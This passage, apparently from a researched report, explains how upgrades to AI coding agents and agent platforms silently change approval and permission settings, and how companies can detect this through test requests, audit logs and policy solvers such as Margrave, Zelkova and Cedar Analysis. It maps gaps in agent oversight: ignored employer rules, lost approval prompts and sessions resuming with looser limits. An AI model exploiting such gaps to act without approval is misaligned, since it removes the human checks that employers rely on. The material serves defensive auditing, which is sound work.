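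Settings can come from the employer, the project, the developer or the command line. For a setting with a single value, such as the starting mode, Claude Code uses the highest-ranking source. It combines rules from different sources, and a deny rule from any source overrides an allow rule from any other. Nothing typed on the command line can override the employer's rules. In Google's coding agent, by contrast, environment variables and command-line options rank above the employer's file, according to *Gemini CLI configuration*. A company that switches products can't assume that its file will still override other settings.

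Project settings files need extra care because they come with code that someone else may have written. Claude Code ignores a project's allow rules until the developer says they trust the folder, but applies its deny and ask rules immediately. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, loads none of a project's settings until the developer trusts it, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

### A renamed key in Visual Studio Code

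GitHub's Copilot can work as an agent in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Developers could let the agent use all its tools without asking for approval by turning on a setting called chat.tools.autoApprove. Version 1.104 of the editor, released on 11 September 2025, replaced that setting with chat.tools.global.autoApprove.

Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) explains that the setting for automatic approval changed "without any automatic migration", so everyone who wanted it had to turn it on again. Microsoft had noticed that people were enabling it without thinking through the consequences. Some mistakenly believed that a narrower setting, which covers only terminal commands, required it. The new version also shows a warning the first time someone tries to use automatic approval.

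The old line can stay in a developer's settings file, but it no longer does anything. What happens next depends on the fallback value:

| Old key in the file | Before the update | After, if the fallback is "ask" | After, if the fallback is "allow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval on | allow | ask | allow |
| Automatic approval off | ask | ask | allow |

Microsoft's fallback was "ask", so the update affected only people who had turned prompts off, and they would soon notice the prompts coming back. In the hypothetical case in the last column, the update would affect people who had chosen to be asked, and their only clue would be that the prompts had stopped. Their settings file would still contain the line that turned automatic approval off.

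Microsoft did carry over another renamed setting in the same release. The values for the key controlling outside tool servers changed from "true" or "false" to "all" or "none", and the update converted the saved values. Google also converted old files when it reorganized Gemini CLI's settings. Google's *Gemini CLI Configuration* dates the new format to 10 September 2025 and the start of automatic migration to 17 September.

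A month before the renaming, Microsoft had merged two lists of terminal commands into one setting. gihyo.jp's *Visual Studio Code⁠Copilot Chatのターミナルコマンドの自動承認機能を実験的に追加* (2025) describes the original version, in which commands on the allow list ran automatically and commands on the deny list needed approval. "Deny" therefore meant "ask", whereas a deny rule in Claude Code blocks the command. In *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025), Microsoft told people with the old lists to expect a warning to migrate.

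Moving such lists by hand is risky because a permission and its exceptions must move together. Suppose the shop's developer allowed every project script except one that resets the order database. If the developer copies the general permission into the new setting but forgets the exception, the agent can reset the database without asking.

Version 1.104 also tightened other approvals. The agent began asking before it edited sensitive files, such as those in system folders, and the editor stopped importing tool servers from other applications by default. But six months later, GitHub (2026) announced that developers could turn global automatic approval on or off by typing "/yolo" in the chat, even though Microsoft had earlier reset this permission to make people think about it.

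### Codex retires a cautious policy

Codex has an approval policy, which determines when it asks for permission, and a sandbox mode, which determines what it can access. Under the "untrusted" policy, it ran commands it recognized as safe reads and asked before running anything that could make a change. OpenAI removed this policy in version 0.149.0 on 20 August 2026.

This change was hard to miss. Blake Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026) reports a test in which the next version of Codex refused to start a session with the old setting. However, following the error message's instruction to "remove this setting" can leave the agent with more freedom than before.

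Crosley recommends replacing "untrusted" with "on-request", which lets commands run inside the sandbox without a prompt when Codex can write to the project folder. For example, the old policy would have required approval before the agent ran a script that rewrites the shop's price list, but the new one would not. Developers can keep more control by making the sandbox read-only or by writing rules for particular commands. Those who had combined "untrusted" with full access to their computer lose the most control, because "on-request" mainly prompts for approval before a command leaves the sandbox or uses the network, and full access already permits both.

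OpenAI's release notes gave only the title of the change, and the explanation was in the description of the code change. Five days after the release, an example on OpenAI's approvals page still recommended the retired value, and anyone who copied it would have got the error.

The same release made Codex stricter in projects that a developer has marked as untrusted, where it now asks before every command unless a rule allows it. This project setting is separate from the other setting that uses the word "untrusted", so a developer who replaced every "untrusted" in the file with "on-request" would break the project setting.

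OpenAI also fixed resumed sessions, which had been "silently falling back to current defaults" instead of keeping their permission profile. If a developer had started a session under strict limits and the defaults were looser, Codex could have asked for approval less often after the session resumed. Claude Code had a similar fault in plan mode, in which the agent proposes changes but does not edit the source code. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) lists a fix for some sessions that ended in plan mode and resumed outside it. A test in a new session would have missed both faults.

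The next Codex release, version 0.150.0, tightened the sandbox by making it fail closed on Linux and Windows, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). Vaughan warns teams with automated jobs that at least one of the recent changes will break something in their setup.

### Claude Code's new starting mode

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it was optional. Claude Code still asked before every file change and shell command by default, which Anthropic described as "a safe default" in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and in late September it extended this to interactive sessions on every plan.

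Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change a week before it took effect. Claude Code shows a notice the first time the new default applies. Developers who had chosen another mode might see a single prompt to switch, and they keep their mode if they decline. A default set by an employer stays in force. Anthropic promised to notify administrators on its Enterprise plan before changing their default.

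For the shop's developer, only the last row of the first table changes. The ask rule for git commit still produces a prompt, so an explicit rule protects against a new default here too. Since 9 November, however, mods (plugins that can alter Claude Code's deeper behavior) make their own tool calls without a prompt, even if the developer's ask rules cover those calls. Anthropic notes that deny rules and the organization's policy still apply.

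Auto mode can also be stricter than what it replaces. It suspends very broad allow rules, such as permission to run any Python program, so that the classifier can check those commands. The rules stay in the file and apply again when the developer leaves auto mode.

Anthropic argues for the change by saying that people rarely read the prompts. Users approved 97 percent of them, although most of those commands were probably harmless. In a commissioned study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each saw one prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers caught six that auto mode missed, so having a person check its decisions would have raised the total only to 943.

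These results suggest that the old prompts offered little protection. The testers were not working on their own projects, though, and may have been less careful than developers who were. Anthropic also reports serious unintended harm in 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode, compared with 6.3 percent with manual approval. But it looked only at sessions its safety system had flagged, and people may use the two modes for different kinds of work.

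If an employer has promised a client that a person will approve every change to its systems, the employer can't keep that promise by using a classifier instead, however accurate the classifier is.

A script can use the command "claude -p" to give Claude Code a task when nobody is there to answer prompts. In Manual mode, Claude Code denies anything that needs approval during these unattended runs, because nobody can give it. On 29 September, Anthropic made the runs start in auto mode if nobody had set a mode and they either used another company's cloud service or had usage reporting turned off. It reversed the change on 16 October.

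If the shop installed each update promptly, its nightly job could have been blocked from running a command on 28 September, allowed to run it on 5 October after the classifier approved it, and blocked again on 17 October. Nobody at the shop would have edited anything. Both changes were public, but an administrator who checked the job only before the first change and after the second would have found no difference.

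### When an employer's rules stop applying

In Claude Code, an employer's settings are meant to override everyone else's. Until version 2.1.74, however, a developer's own allow rule could override an employer's ask rule, according to Anthropic. If an employer required approval before `git push` and a developer had allowed all git commands, the agent could have pushed code without asking, even though the employer's settings file was correct.

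In June 2026, version 2.1.163 fixed a fault that sometimes kept an organization's permission rules from applying. According to VibeCodeHQ, the fault occurred when the program started with a fresh settings folder and was still fetching the rules. It may therefore have been most likely to appear in a new employee's first session. Anthropic has confirmed both faults by listing the fixes, but there is no public count of affected companies and no evidence that an agent caused damage because of them.

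An employer's file can also be in the wrong place. In March 2026, Claude Code stopped reading an old location for employers' settings on Windows. Anthropic had already deprecated it and listed the removal as a breaking change. Suppose the shop has a Team plan, and its administrator had saved a file there that sets Manual mode and denies git push. If the administrator missed the change and the developers have no rules of their own, this is what happens as they update:

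| Date | Does Claude Code read the file? | git push | Command without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Yes | deny | ask |
| April 2026 | No | ask | ask |
| September 2026 | No | classifier decides | classifier decides |

In April, the shop's ban on publishing code no longer applies because the file is missing, but a developer still sees a prompt. By September, the built-in default has changed as well, and the prompt is gone. Anthropic had said that nothing would change for teams whose administrator had set a default, but that holds only if Claude Code can find the setting. Each developer would have seen a notice about auto mode and might reasonably have assumed that the administrator had approved it.

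Anthropic has since made some of these failures safer. Since 24 September, if Claude Code finds an employer's policy on Windows but cannot read it, it no longer falls back to one that the user can edit. But on 20 October, it became less restrictive and stopped applying the list of permitted tool servers to certain servers that the employer had configured. Anthropic warned that such a server, if left off the list, "now loads on upgrade" and told administrators to block it separately.

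### Automatic updates and shared files

Automatic updates deliver repairs quickly but leave a company little time to test a change in approvals. GitHub (2026) reported that in mid-2026 Visual Studio Code began waiting two hours before automatically installing a newly published extension. A publisher might be able to withdraw an obviously broken release in that time, but the shop would hardly have time to check whether its agent still asks for approval before running a refund script.

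Employers can also limit which versions their staff use. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) describes settings for a minimum and maximum version. Claude Code won't start if its version is outside that range. If the shop had set 2.1.227 as the maximum, it would have kept Manual mode as the built-in default in August, because the new default required at least 2.1.228. But it would also have missed the fix to plan mode in 2.1.246. Releases from before June 2026 presumably don't recognize the minimum-version setting and would start anyway.

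What needs approval can change even when the coding agent stays on a fixed version. Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its servers. For many sessions, the classifier now runs there too, so its judgments could change without any update to the developer's computer.

Different versions can also read the same file differently. In September 2026, Anthropic added a shorter way to stop Claude Code from crediting itself in code changes. The new value is invalid in older versions, which skip the whole settings file that contains it. If someone at the shop added it to the project's shared file, colleagues who had not updated would lose every rule in that file, including the ban on git push. Anthropic advises teams to keep the older form in files that several versions share.

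## How can customers detect a change that nobody reported?

A customer can find many unreported changes by sending the platform the same requests before and after an upgrade and comparing the responses. Exported settings, audit logs and vendor notices also help, but each misses some kinds of change.

### A procedure for one upgrade

Suppose the vendor will upgrade the platform behind the online shop's support agent next month, and the shop can try the new version in a separate environment first. The administrator could proceed like this:

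1. List every agent and every identity an agent uses, and name an owner for each.
2. Export the settings that limit them, including roles, access lists, approval rules and logging.
3. Send a set of test requests, save the answers with the exported settings, and have the security team approve both as the baseline.
4. Copy the production environment and upgrade the copy.
5. Export the settings and send the same test requests there.
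6. Find the reason for every difference before upgrading production.
7. Repeat the tests in production after the upgrade, and then every night.

A migration can make even the list of agents incomplete. Microsoft's admin center shows companies how many agents they have and helps them find those without an owner. Microsoft's Defender security tools also find agents, but the company announced that from 1 July 2026 they would stop finding those in other companies' clouds through the existing connections. Customers had to set up a new connection to keep seeing them.

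The trial environment should be a copy of production because a newly created one may have different defaults, as ServiceNow's new instances do. Many vendors upgrade all their customers at once and offer no trial. In that case, the shop can record a baseline and run the nightly tests. If one of the tests covers a setting that has changed, it should reveal a lasting change within about a day.

### Writing test requests

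Most test requests should be ones the platform is supposed to refuse or hold for approval. They also have to be harmless if the platform wrongly allows them, so the shop could use an invented customer and send any refund to its own account.

If a tester asks the support agent for a forbidden refund and it declines, the platform's own check may still be missing, because the AI model may have declined without it. Calling the refund tool directly under the agent's identity avoids this problem. The payment system might also block a refund that the agent platform allowed, which would hide the missing check. Saving the error message with each answer helps testers tell what blocked the refund.

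The set also needs some requests that should succeed. If the test account's password has expired, the platform refuses everything, so its refusal of the forbidden requests doesn't show that the settings meant to block them still work.

Limits on amounts need a test at the exact limit. Classmethod's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore にPolicy機能(プレビュー)が追加されました* shows how to write a rule in AWS's AgentCore that permits refunds only below a set amount. According to AWS, AgentCore refuses any request that no policy permits. With a limit of 100 euros, it should therefore allow a refund of 99 euros and refuse one of 100. If somebody changed "below" to "up to", only the result of the 100-euro test would change.

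### What each kind of evidence reveals

| What happened | Exported settings | Test request | Audit log | Vendor notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague loosened the refund rule | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| A vendor's script rewrote a role | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| The vendor changed a fallback value | No | Yes | Only after somebody's request goes through | If announced |
| The platform does not enforce a displayed setting | No | Yes | Only after somebody's request goes through | Not until the vendor knows |
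| Somebody used the extra access | No | No | Usually | Rarely |

Each "yes" for test requests assumes that the shop has a test for that case.

When a platform displays a setting but does not enforce it, as with the chat restriction in Amazon Quick, the export looks correct and the vendor may have nothing to announce. The log contains no sign of the fault until somebody takes an action the setting should have blocked, and even then the entry may look like any other permitted action. Of the four methods, only a test request can reveal the fault before that happens, because it checks the effective permission directly.

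A setting can also appear before the platform fully enforces it. *Power Platform admin center* (2025), cloudscout.one's copy of a Microsoft notice, describes five new agent settings in Power Platform, a set of tools for building business apps. Microsoft would gradually "start honoring" these settings from 6 October 2025. An administrator who used one to turn off an agent that week presumably couldn't tell from the setting alone whether Microsoft had started enforcing it for their company.

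An export should also include each rule's mode, because AgentCore's log-only policies block nothing. Microsoft offers a similar report-only mode for rules about agents in Entra, its service for managing accounts and sign-ins. Such a mode is still useful during an upgrade, when the shop could use it to test a stricter refund rule for a week and see which legitimate refunds the rule would have stopped.

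### Logs and notices can change too

A log search may miss an agent because of how the vendor classifies it. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* says that Entra's audit logs record agent events under the base identity type. Many agents would presumably appear there as service principals, Microsoft's term for service identities. An investigator who searched only for a separate "agent" category could find nothing.

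Some customers used Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, to block risky actions. Microsoft warned them that their existing blocking rules would stop working on 1 July 2026 unless they defined new ones. Alerts from those rules would end too, and customers would have to build replacements from a different table of events. Microsoft was also moving its inventory of agents to a new table, so customers had to update their saved searches.

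A company that missed this notice could have lost a block and the alert attached to it on the same day. Even a well-prepared company may have had a short gap in coverage, because Microsoft did not release the page for defining the new rules until 1 July. A test request that morning would have shown whether the block still worked.

Administrators can use vendor notices to decide what to check, but the dates in them often change. Microsoft (2025) announced that administrators with its AI Admin role would be able to deploy agents once a more senior administrator had consented. It planned to finish the rollout by late September 2025 but later postponed this to early October. If the shop had tested the role on the original completion date and seen no difference, it might have wrongly concluded that the change didn't affect it.

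Important entries can also be hard to spot. In the November 2026 section of AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an updated policy for an AWS-managed role comes right after news about a new region. AWS recommends subscribing to the feed, but someone still has to recognize which entries concern permissions.

### How many test requests are enough?

Suppose the shop's support agent has five tools, and the shop expects these answers for four roles:

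| Role | Read record | Send email | Issue refund | Export records | Delete record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | allow | ask | deny | deny | deny |
| Support employee | allow | allow | ask | deny | deny |
| Supervisor | allow | allow | allow | ask | deny |
| Administrator | allow | allow | allow | ask | ask |

The shop has three classes of data, about private customers, business customers and its own staff. Employees can reach the agent through web chat or email. Testing every combination would take

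4 roles × 5 tools × 3 data classes × 2 channels = 120 requests

At one minute each, 120 requests take two hours. A larger company with 20 roles, 40 tools, five data classes and three channels would need 12,000 requests, or 200 hours. Software can send most of them, but a person has to write down the expected answers and investigate any that differ.

Twenty requests are enough to test each role with each tool once. If the shop varies the data class and the channel across these requests, they can also cover every other pair of values, such as a trainee using email or a refund to a staff member. Software testers call this pairwise testing.

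If the upgrade lets trainees issue refunds everywhere, six of the 120 answers change (three data classes in two channels). The pairwise set always includes one of the six. Twenty requests chosen at random would miss all six about a third of the time:

(100/120) × (99/119) × (98/118) × (97/117) × (96/116) × (95/115) ≈ 0.33

However, the pairwise set tests a trainee's refund in only one channel. If the upgrade removed the check for email and the test used web chat, the shop would miss the change. Refunds, exports and deletions are hard to undo, so the shop could repeat the 12 tests that cover those three tools in the other channel. That brings the total to 32 requests, a little over a quarter of the full set.

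A fault that affects only one class of data could still escape. To choose further tests, the shop could give each untested combination a rough score:

priority = harm if the platform wrongly allows it × chance that the upgrade changed it

Suppose the release notes mention changes to how the platform handles staff data. The shop might rate a trainee's export of staff records 5 for harm and 3 for chance, then multiply them for a score of 15. Reading a private customer's order might rate 1 for each, for a score of 1. These ratings are guesses, but the shop can use them to run the most important tests first. Given the faults in Codex and Claude Code, it would also be sensible to repeat a few high-scoring tests in a resumed session.

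### What current monitoring tools cover

Several tools can export settings and compare them automatically. One is Microsoft's Tenant Configuration Management, which works with a company's tenant, its separate area in Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft, an administrator takes a snapshot of the current settings and can use it directly as a baseline. A monitor then compares the tenant with the baseline and reports each property that differs. *UTCM* (dstreefkerk, 2026), an evaluation of the preview version, reports that the monitor runs every six hours.

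Microsoft deletes snapshots after seven days, so the shop would have to download its baseline before an upgrade that takes two weeks. Microsoft also sets a monthly quota, and a company that exceeds it can't create new snapshots, according to *Create configuration snapshots* (2026), a page of Microsoft's documentation. If the shop used up its quota before the upgrade, it could have none left for the comparison afterward.

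Microsoft says the tool covers more than 200 settings in six products: Defender, Entra, Exchange Online, Intune, Purview and Teams. Copilot and Copilot Studio are not included. The tool may still detect some changes to an agent's account, because Microsoft lists service principals among the objects it can monitor, with properties such as whether the account is enabled and who has access to it. An approval prompt for a refund tool is a different kind of setting, and the monitoring tool probably wouldn't detect its removal.

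Entra also has a backup feature that saves directory settings once a day and can report differences. *Supported objects and recoverable properties in Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery* (2026) confirms that this feature covers agent identities as service principals, but only for a fixed list of properties.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA says its free tool, ScubaGear, reads a company's Microsoft 365 settings, compares them with CISA's recommended policies and writes a report. The report may not show a change since last week, because the tool compares settings with the recommendations rather than with earlier settings. If the shop had stricter settings than CISA recommends and an upgrade loosened them to CISA's level, the report would still show a pass. The shop could catch this by keeping the raw results from before the upgrade and comparing them with the new ones.

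ScubaGear has baselines for seven products, but none specifically for Copilot or agents. The closest is the one for Power Platform, a suite that includes a tool for building custom chatbots, according to CISA's *Microsoft Power Platform*. US federal civilian agencies have to follow the mandatory policies in these baselines, but under CISA's *BOD 25-01*, that requirement lapses for any baseline that CISA doesn't update within a year.

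AWS Config, which records changes to a customer's AWS resources, covers more agent settings than the Microsoft tools do. By May 2026, it covered several parts of AgentCore, such as the gateways through which agents reach their tools. In June, AWS added the individual tools behind a gateway (AWS, 2026). Since 2 September, AWS Config has also recorded AgentCore policies and certain enforced guardrails, which are among 60 new resource types (AWS, 2026). Before then, someone could have raised the refund limit in a policy without AWS Config recording it. AWS Config records the new types automatically only for customers who have chosen to record everything.

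Amazon Quick's permission profiles were not on the May list, and AWS did not add them in June or September. Even if Config had recorded the profiles, the record would not have shown that the chat restriction had failed. According to AWS, Config collects its information by requesting descriptions of resources from each service, and Quick would have returned a correct profile.

Salesforce's Setup Audit Trail records changes to an organization's settings and who made them. This can help an administrator trace configuration drift to the colleague who added an exception. There is no reason to expect an entry when Salesforce introduces a new fallback value in its own software, because nobody in the organization made that change. An administrator could check whether the trail covers a particular agent setting by changing that setting in a sandbox and looking for an entry.

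All these tools mainly examine stored settings. A semantic diff can help sort the differences they report, but it needs an accurate description of how the platform interprets the settings.

### When monitoring tools return wrong answers

Companies can also use AI agents to look for configuration drift, but the agents depend on monitoring tools that may fail. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a tool appears to work but returns nothing.

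The researchers used AIOpsLab, a set of tasks from Microsoft Research in which small cloud applications develop faults. An agent has to notice a fault, locate it or explain its cause. In some runs, they made the tool that reads either logs or performance metrics return empty text without an error message. They ran each task five times with the open model gpt-oss:120b and allowed the agent up to 45 steps.

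RIVA, which splits the work between two agents, was compared with a single agent that does everything. One RIVA agent decides what to check and judges the results, and the other chooses and runs the tools. The first can reach a conclusion about a setting only after the second has checked it in *K* different ways.

| System | Success with working tools | Success with faulty log tool | Success with faulty metrics tool |
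|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a faulty tool, RIVA's average success rate was 50.0 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for the single agent. But the single agent succeeded only 28.0 percent of the time when every tool worked, so faulty tools barely hurt it overall, and most of RIVA's advantage existed without them. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to dividing the work between two agents, although RIVA did no better than the single agent when one check was enough.

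Strangely, RIVA also did better with a broken tool than with working ones. The RIVA paper reports that an empty log can help a single agent notice a fault because the agent turns to the shorter, clearer metrics. That may explain some of the improvement, and chance may explain the rest. But on tasks that required locating the fault, a second check didn't solve the problem, and RIVA's success rate fell from 40 to 20 percent when a tool was broken.

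The zeros for *K* = 3 occurred because AIOpsLab didn't offer three different ways to check the same thing, and the agents kept looking until they ran out of steps. A company that requires more independent checks than its platform allows could get no answer.

The experiment did not involve agent permissions, and newer models would probably succeed more often. An empty answer is also easier to suspect than a plausible but wrong one. Even so, checking in two ways suits the online shop, whose administrator can read the refund rule and also try a forbidden refund. If an export of exceptions to the approval rules comes back empty, the administrator should first check that the export worked. An old search of Microsoft's agent inventory could mislead in the same way if the table still accepted searches after Microsoft had stopped filling it.

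### What companies report about their own checks

Two surveys from autumn 2026 suggest that many companies lack a good baseline. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports on a Syskit survey of 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at US and UK organizations with at least 500 employees. Only 43 percent had completed a thorough review of permissions before deploying AI tools such as Copilot. The others had done a partial review or none.

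In the same survey, 91 percent of respondents were confident that they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach, but only 22 percent had a formal policy on what agents may access. 4 percent could produce a complete report on access to sensitive data within an hour, and 55 percent would need a day or longer. A company that needs a day for one report is unlikely to produce one before and after every upgrade.

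The second survey, reported by Zorz (2026) in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 84 percent claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49 percent could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35 percent therefore claimed visibility without being able to see and audit every action. When respondents chose their two main controls for AI, about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice.

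Both surveys rely on respondents' descriptions of their own companies, and security vendors have an interest in the results. Syskit sells governance software for Microsoft 365, so it benefits if customers worry about permissions. The commentary in Zorz's article comes from an executive at Illumio, which sells software that limits connections between systems. The gap between confidence and evidence is still believable, since respondents had little reason to make their own companies look unprepared. But a permission review before deployment shows only what an agent could reach at that time, and even a company that did a thorough review may never have repeated it after an upgrade.

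## How can two versions of an agent's permissions be compared?

The most useful comparison lists every request that produces different results under the two versions. Comparing the text of the settings can't produce that list, and test requests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. Programs called solvers can cover every case, but they require the platform's rules for interpreting the settings, which customers seldom know in full.

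### Where a text comparison goes wrong

A text comparison can flag changes that make no difference. Suppose the online shop's administrator splits the rule "supervisors may read customer and staff records" into two rules, one for each kind of record. The comparison shows one line removed and two added, although supervisors can read the same records as before. Microsoft's renaming of the Foundry roles would have caused the same kind of false alarm. A text comparison also misses any upgrade that changes only a fallback value, which is more dangerous than a false alarm.

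It is better to compare what the settings permit. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, treat a policy as the set of requests it permits. Two policies are then equivalent if they permit exactly the same requests, however different their wording. For an agent, that set depends on both the stored configuration and the version of the platform. Let A1 be the set of requests the agent's platform allows before an upgrade and A2 the set it allows afterward:

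added access = A2 − A1

lost access = A1 − A2

The minus sign removes from the first set everything that is also in the second. Comparing only the sizes of the sets can miss changes. If an upgrade adds three requests and removes three others, the sizes match even though the permissions for six requests have changed.

A1 and A2 include requests with the answer "ask", so lost approvals need a formula of their own. Let F1 and F2 be the smaller sets of requests that the platform allows without asking anyone. The upgrade has removed an approval wherever a request was already in A1 and has newly entered F:

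lost approvals = A1 ∩ (F2 − F1)

### The support agent before and after an upgrade

Suppose the shop has stored four rules for its support agent, and the platform refuses anything that no rule covers:

| Who starts the agent | Tool | Records | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support employee | Read record | (nothing) | not needed |
| Support employee | Issue refund | (nothing) | (nothing) |
| Supervisor | Read record | customers, staff | not needed |
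| Supervisor | Export records | (nothing) | (nothing) |

Supervisors approve refunds, so no rule lets them request one. An administrator approves exports.

In version 1 of the platform, a rule that names no records covers only customer records, and a missing approval entry means the agent must ask for approval. The vendor changes both defaults in version 2. Without any edit by the shop, a rule that names no records now covers all records, and a missing approval entry means that nobody has to approve.

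Two roles, three tools and two kinds of records make 12 possible requests:

| Started by | Tool | Records | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support employee | Read | Customers | allow | allow | |
| Support employee | Read | Staff | deny | allow | added |
| Support employee | Refund | Customers | ask | allow | approval lost |
| Support employee | Refund | Staff | deny | allow | added |
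| Support employee | Export | Customers | deny | deny | |
| Support employee | Export | Staff | deny | deny | |
| Supervisor | Read | Customers | allow | allow | |
| Supervisor | Read | Staff | allow | allow | |
| Supervisor | Refund | Customers | deny | deny | |
| Supervisor | Refund | Staff | deny | deny | |
| Supervisor | Export | Customers | ask | allow | approval lost |
| Supervisor | Export | Staff | deny | allow | added |

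Version 1 allows five requests and requires approval for two of them. Version 2 allows the same five plus three more, all without approval. A2 − A1 contains the three added requests. A1 − A2 is empty, so nobody at the shop complains about losing access. F2 − F1 contains the five requests that are newly allowed without approval, which are the three additions and the two that used to need it.

If the administrator compared only which requests are allowed and denied, they would find the three additions but miss that customer refunds no longer need approval. Customer refunds are probably much more common than staff refunds, but the change to staff refunds may still be the most worrying because both limits on them have disappeared. A support employee can now refund a colleague's order without a supervisor seeing it.

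### How a solver finds a difference

Twelve requests fit in a table, but real requests also have amounts, dates and other details. If refunds can range from one cent to 1,000 euros, each refund row covers 100,000 possible requests.

A solver avoids listing them. It treats the request as an unknown and each policy as a formula, then looks for a request that satisfies one formula but not the other. Suppose the old policy permits refunds below 100 euros and the new one permits refunds up to 100 euros. To find added access, the solver looks for an amount that satisfies

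amount ≤ 100 and not (amount < 100)

Only 100 euros satisfies the formula. The solver deduces this from the two conditions without trying other amounts. If no amount satisfied the formula, the solver could prove that too, which would mean the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. Swapping the two policies in the formula finds access that the new policy removes.

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, an early tool for comparing policies written in a language called XACML. Margrave turns each policy into a decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a request, such as whether the person making it is a student. Each path through the diagram ends in one of four results: permit, deny, not applicable, or ruled out by the administrator as an impossible combination of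 answers. To compare two policies, Margrave follows both diagrams together and records the old and new results at the end of each path, which gives 16 possible pairs.

Fisler and colleagues tried this on a university's grading policy. Teaching assistants were supposed to handle internal grades, and professors external ones. A careless revision gave the assistants all the rights of a professor. Margrave listed eight newly permitted combinations, four of which involved external grades. An administrator could notice the mistake from this list without first writing a rule that assistants must not assign external grades. After a correction, the list contained only internal grades.

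Margrave also handled a larger policy from real conference-management software, which depended on 50 yes-or-no properties. Those properties allow more than a quadrillion combinations, but Margrave's diagram needed only 1,268 nodes because many paths share the same ending. On a computer of that time, loading the policy took about two seconds and comparing two versions took two milliseconds.

The answer depends on which situations the administrator says are possible. In the grading example, one reported problem involved a person who was both a professor and a student. Margrave can exclude that combination, but only the university knows whether such a person exists. The shop would likewise have to decide whether anyone can be both a support employee and a supervisor, since that person might get both sets of permissions.

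Margrave supports only part of XACML and does not track obligations, which are duties attached to a decision, such as notifying someone. If a policy expressed "ask a supervisor first" as an obligation, Margrave would presumably not detect if that obligation were removed.

### AWS's check for new access

In November 2023, AWS announced a check that customers can use to detect when a new version of a policy is more permissive than the previous one (*IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning*).

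In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the original policy lets people start and stop a server only if its owner tag matches their username. The new policy permits the same two actions but leaves out that condition. A list of permitted actions would look the same for both, but the new policy fails the check because people could now stop each other's servers.

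The check relies on Zelkova, an AWS program that translates policies into logic. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, Zelkova then runs several solvers on the result. These are SMT solvers, which can handle text and numbers as well as true-or-false statements. In rare cases they can't determine whether a policy grants new access, and AWS then fails the check, so a failure is occasionally a false alarm. A pass therefore gives high assurance that the new policy grants no new access.

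A failed check identifies only one responsible statement at a time, so the customer has to correct it and run the check again to find any others. The check also detects only access that the new policy adds. To find lost access, a customer could swap the policies and check whether the old one grants anything that the new one doesn't.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a large change made in small steps. If the security team approves one small exception a month, each becomes part of the next month's starting point, and no single check shows how far the policy has moved in a year. AWS also lets customers compare a policy against a fixed reference policy that sets the maximum access. The shop could write one reference policy for all its agents and have its release process reject any policy that exceeds it. AutoCedar also sets a minimum, a set of requests that the final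 policy must allow, so that a new version can't pass by refusing everything.

### Cedar's four verdicts

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for writing access policies. A Cedar policy set consists of "permit" and "forbid" rules, and Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a tool that compares two policy sets and reports one of four results for each kind of user, action and resource: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, which means that each set allows something the other doesn't.

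AWS demonstrates the tool on a photo-sharing app. The original policy lets people view their own photos and anyone's public image files. A developer splits it into three simpler rules:

1. Permit owners to view their photos.
2. Permit everyone to view image files.
3. Forbid everyone from viewing private files.

The new version looks equivalent, but the tool reports that it is less permissive. The third rule overrides the first, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. The developer can fix this by making the privacy condition an exception to the second rule, and the tool then reports that the two versions are equivalent.

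*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the translation from Cedar into logic as sound, complete and decidable. "Sound" means that if the analysis finds no difference, there is none. "Complete" means every difference it reports is real. "Decidable" means there is a method that always reaches an answer eventually.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) uses Lean, a proof-checking language, to verify these guarantees for five analyses from an AWS service. One analysis tests whether a policy set allows everything that a second set does, and another tests whether two sets are equivalent. In tests on eight example applications, the solver took a median of under 40 milliseconds per query. The tool found redundant rules or rules that hid each other in three of the eight.

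The proofs assume that the solver is correct and that the data about users and resources is well formed. They cover the Lean version of the analyses, but the production service runs a translation into Rust, another programming language. AWS tests the Rust version against the Lean version every day with random inputs.

| Tool | If it finds no added access | If it reports added access |
|---|---|---|
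| Margrave | There is none in the part of XACML it supports, given the stated constraints | The tool shows which combinations changed and how |
| AWS's check | High assurance that there is none | Usually real, but occasionally an unclear case |
| Cedar Analysis | Proof that there is none, if the assumptions hold | At least one such request exists |

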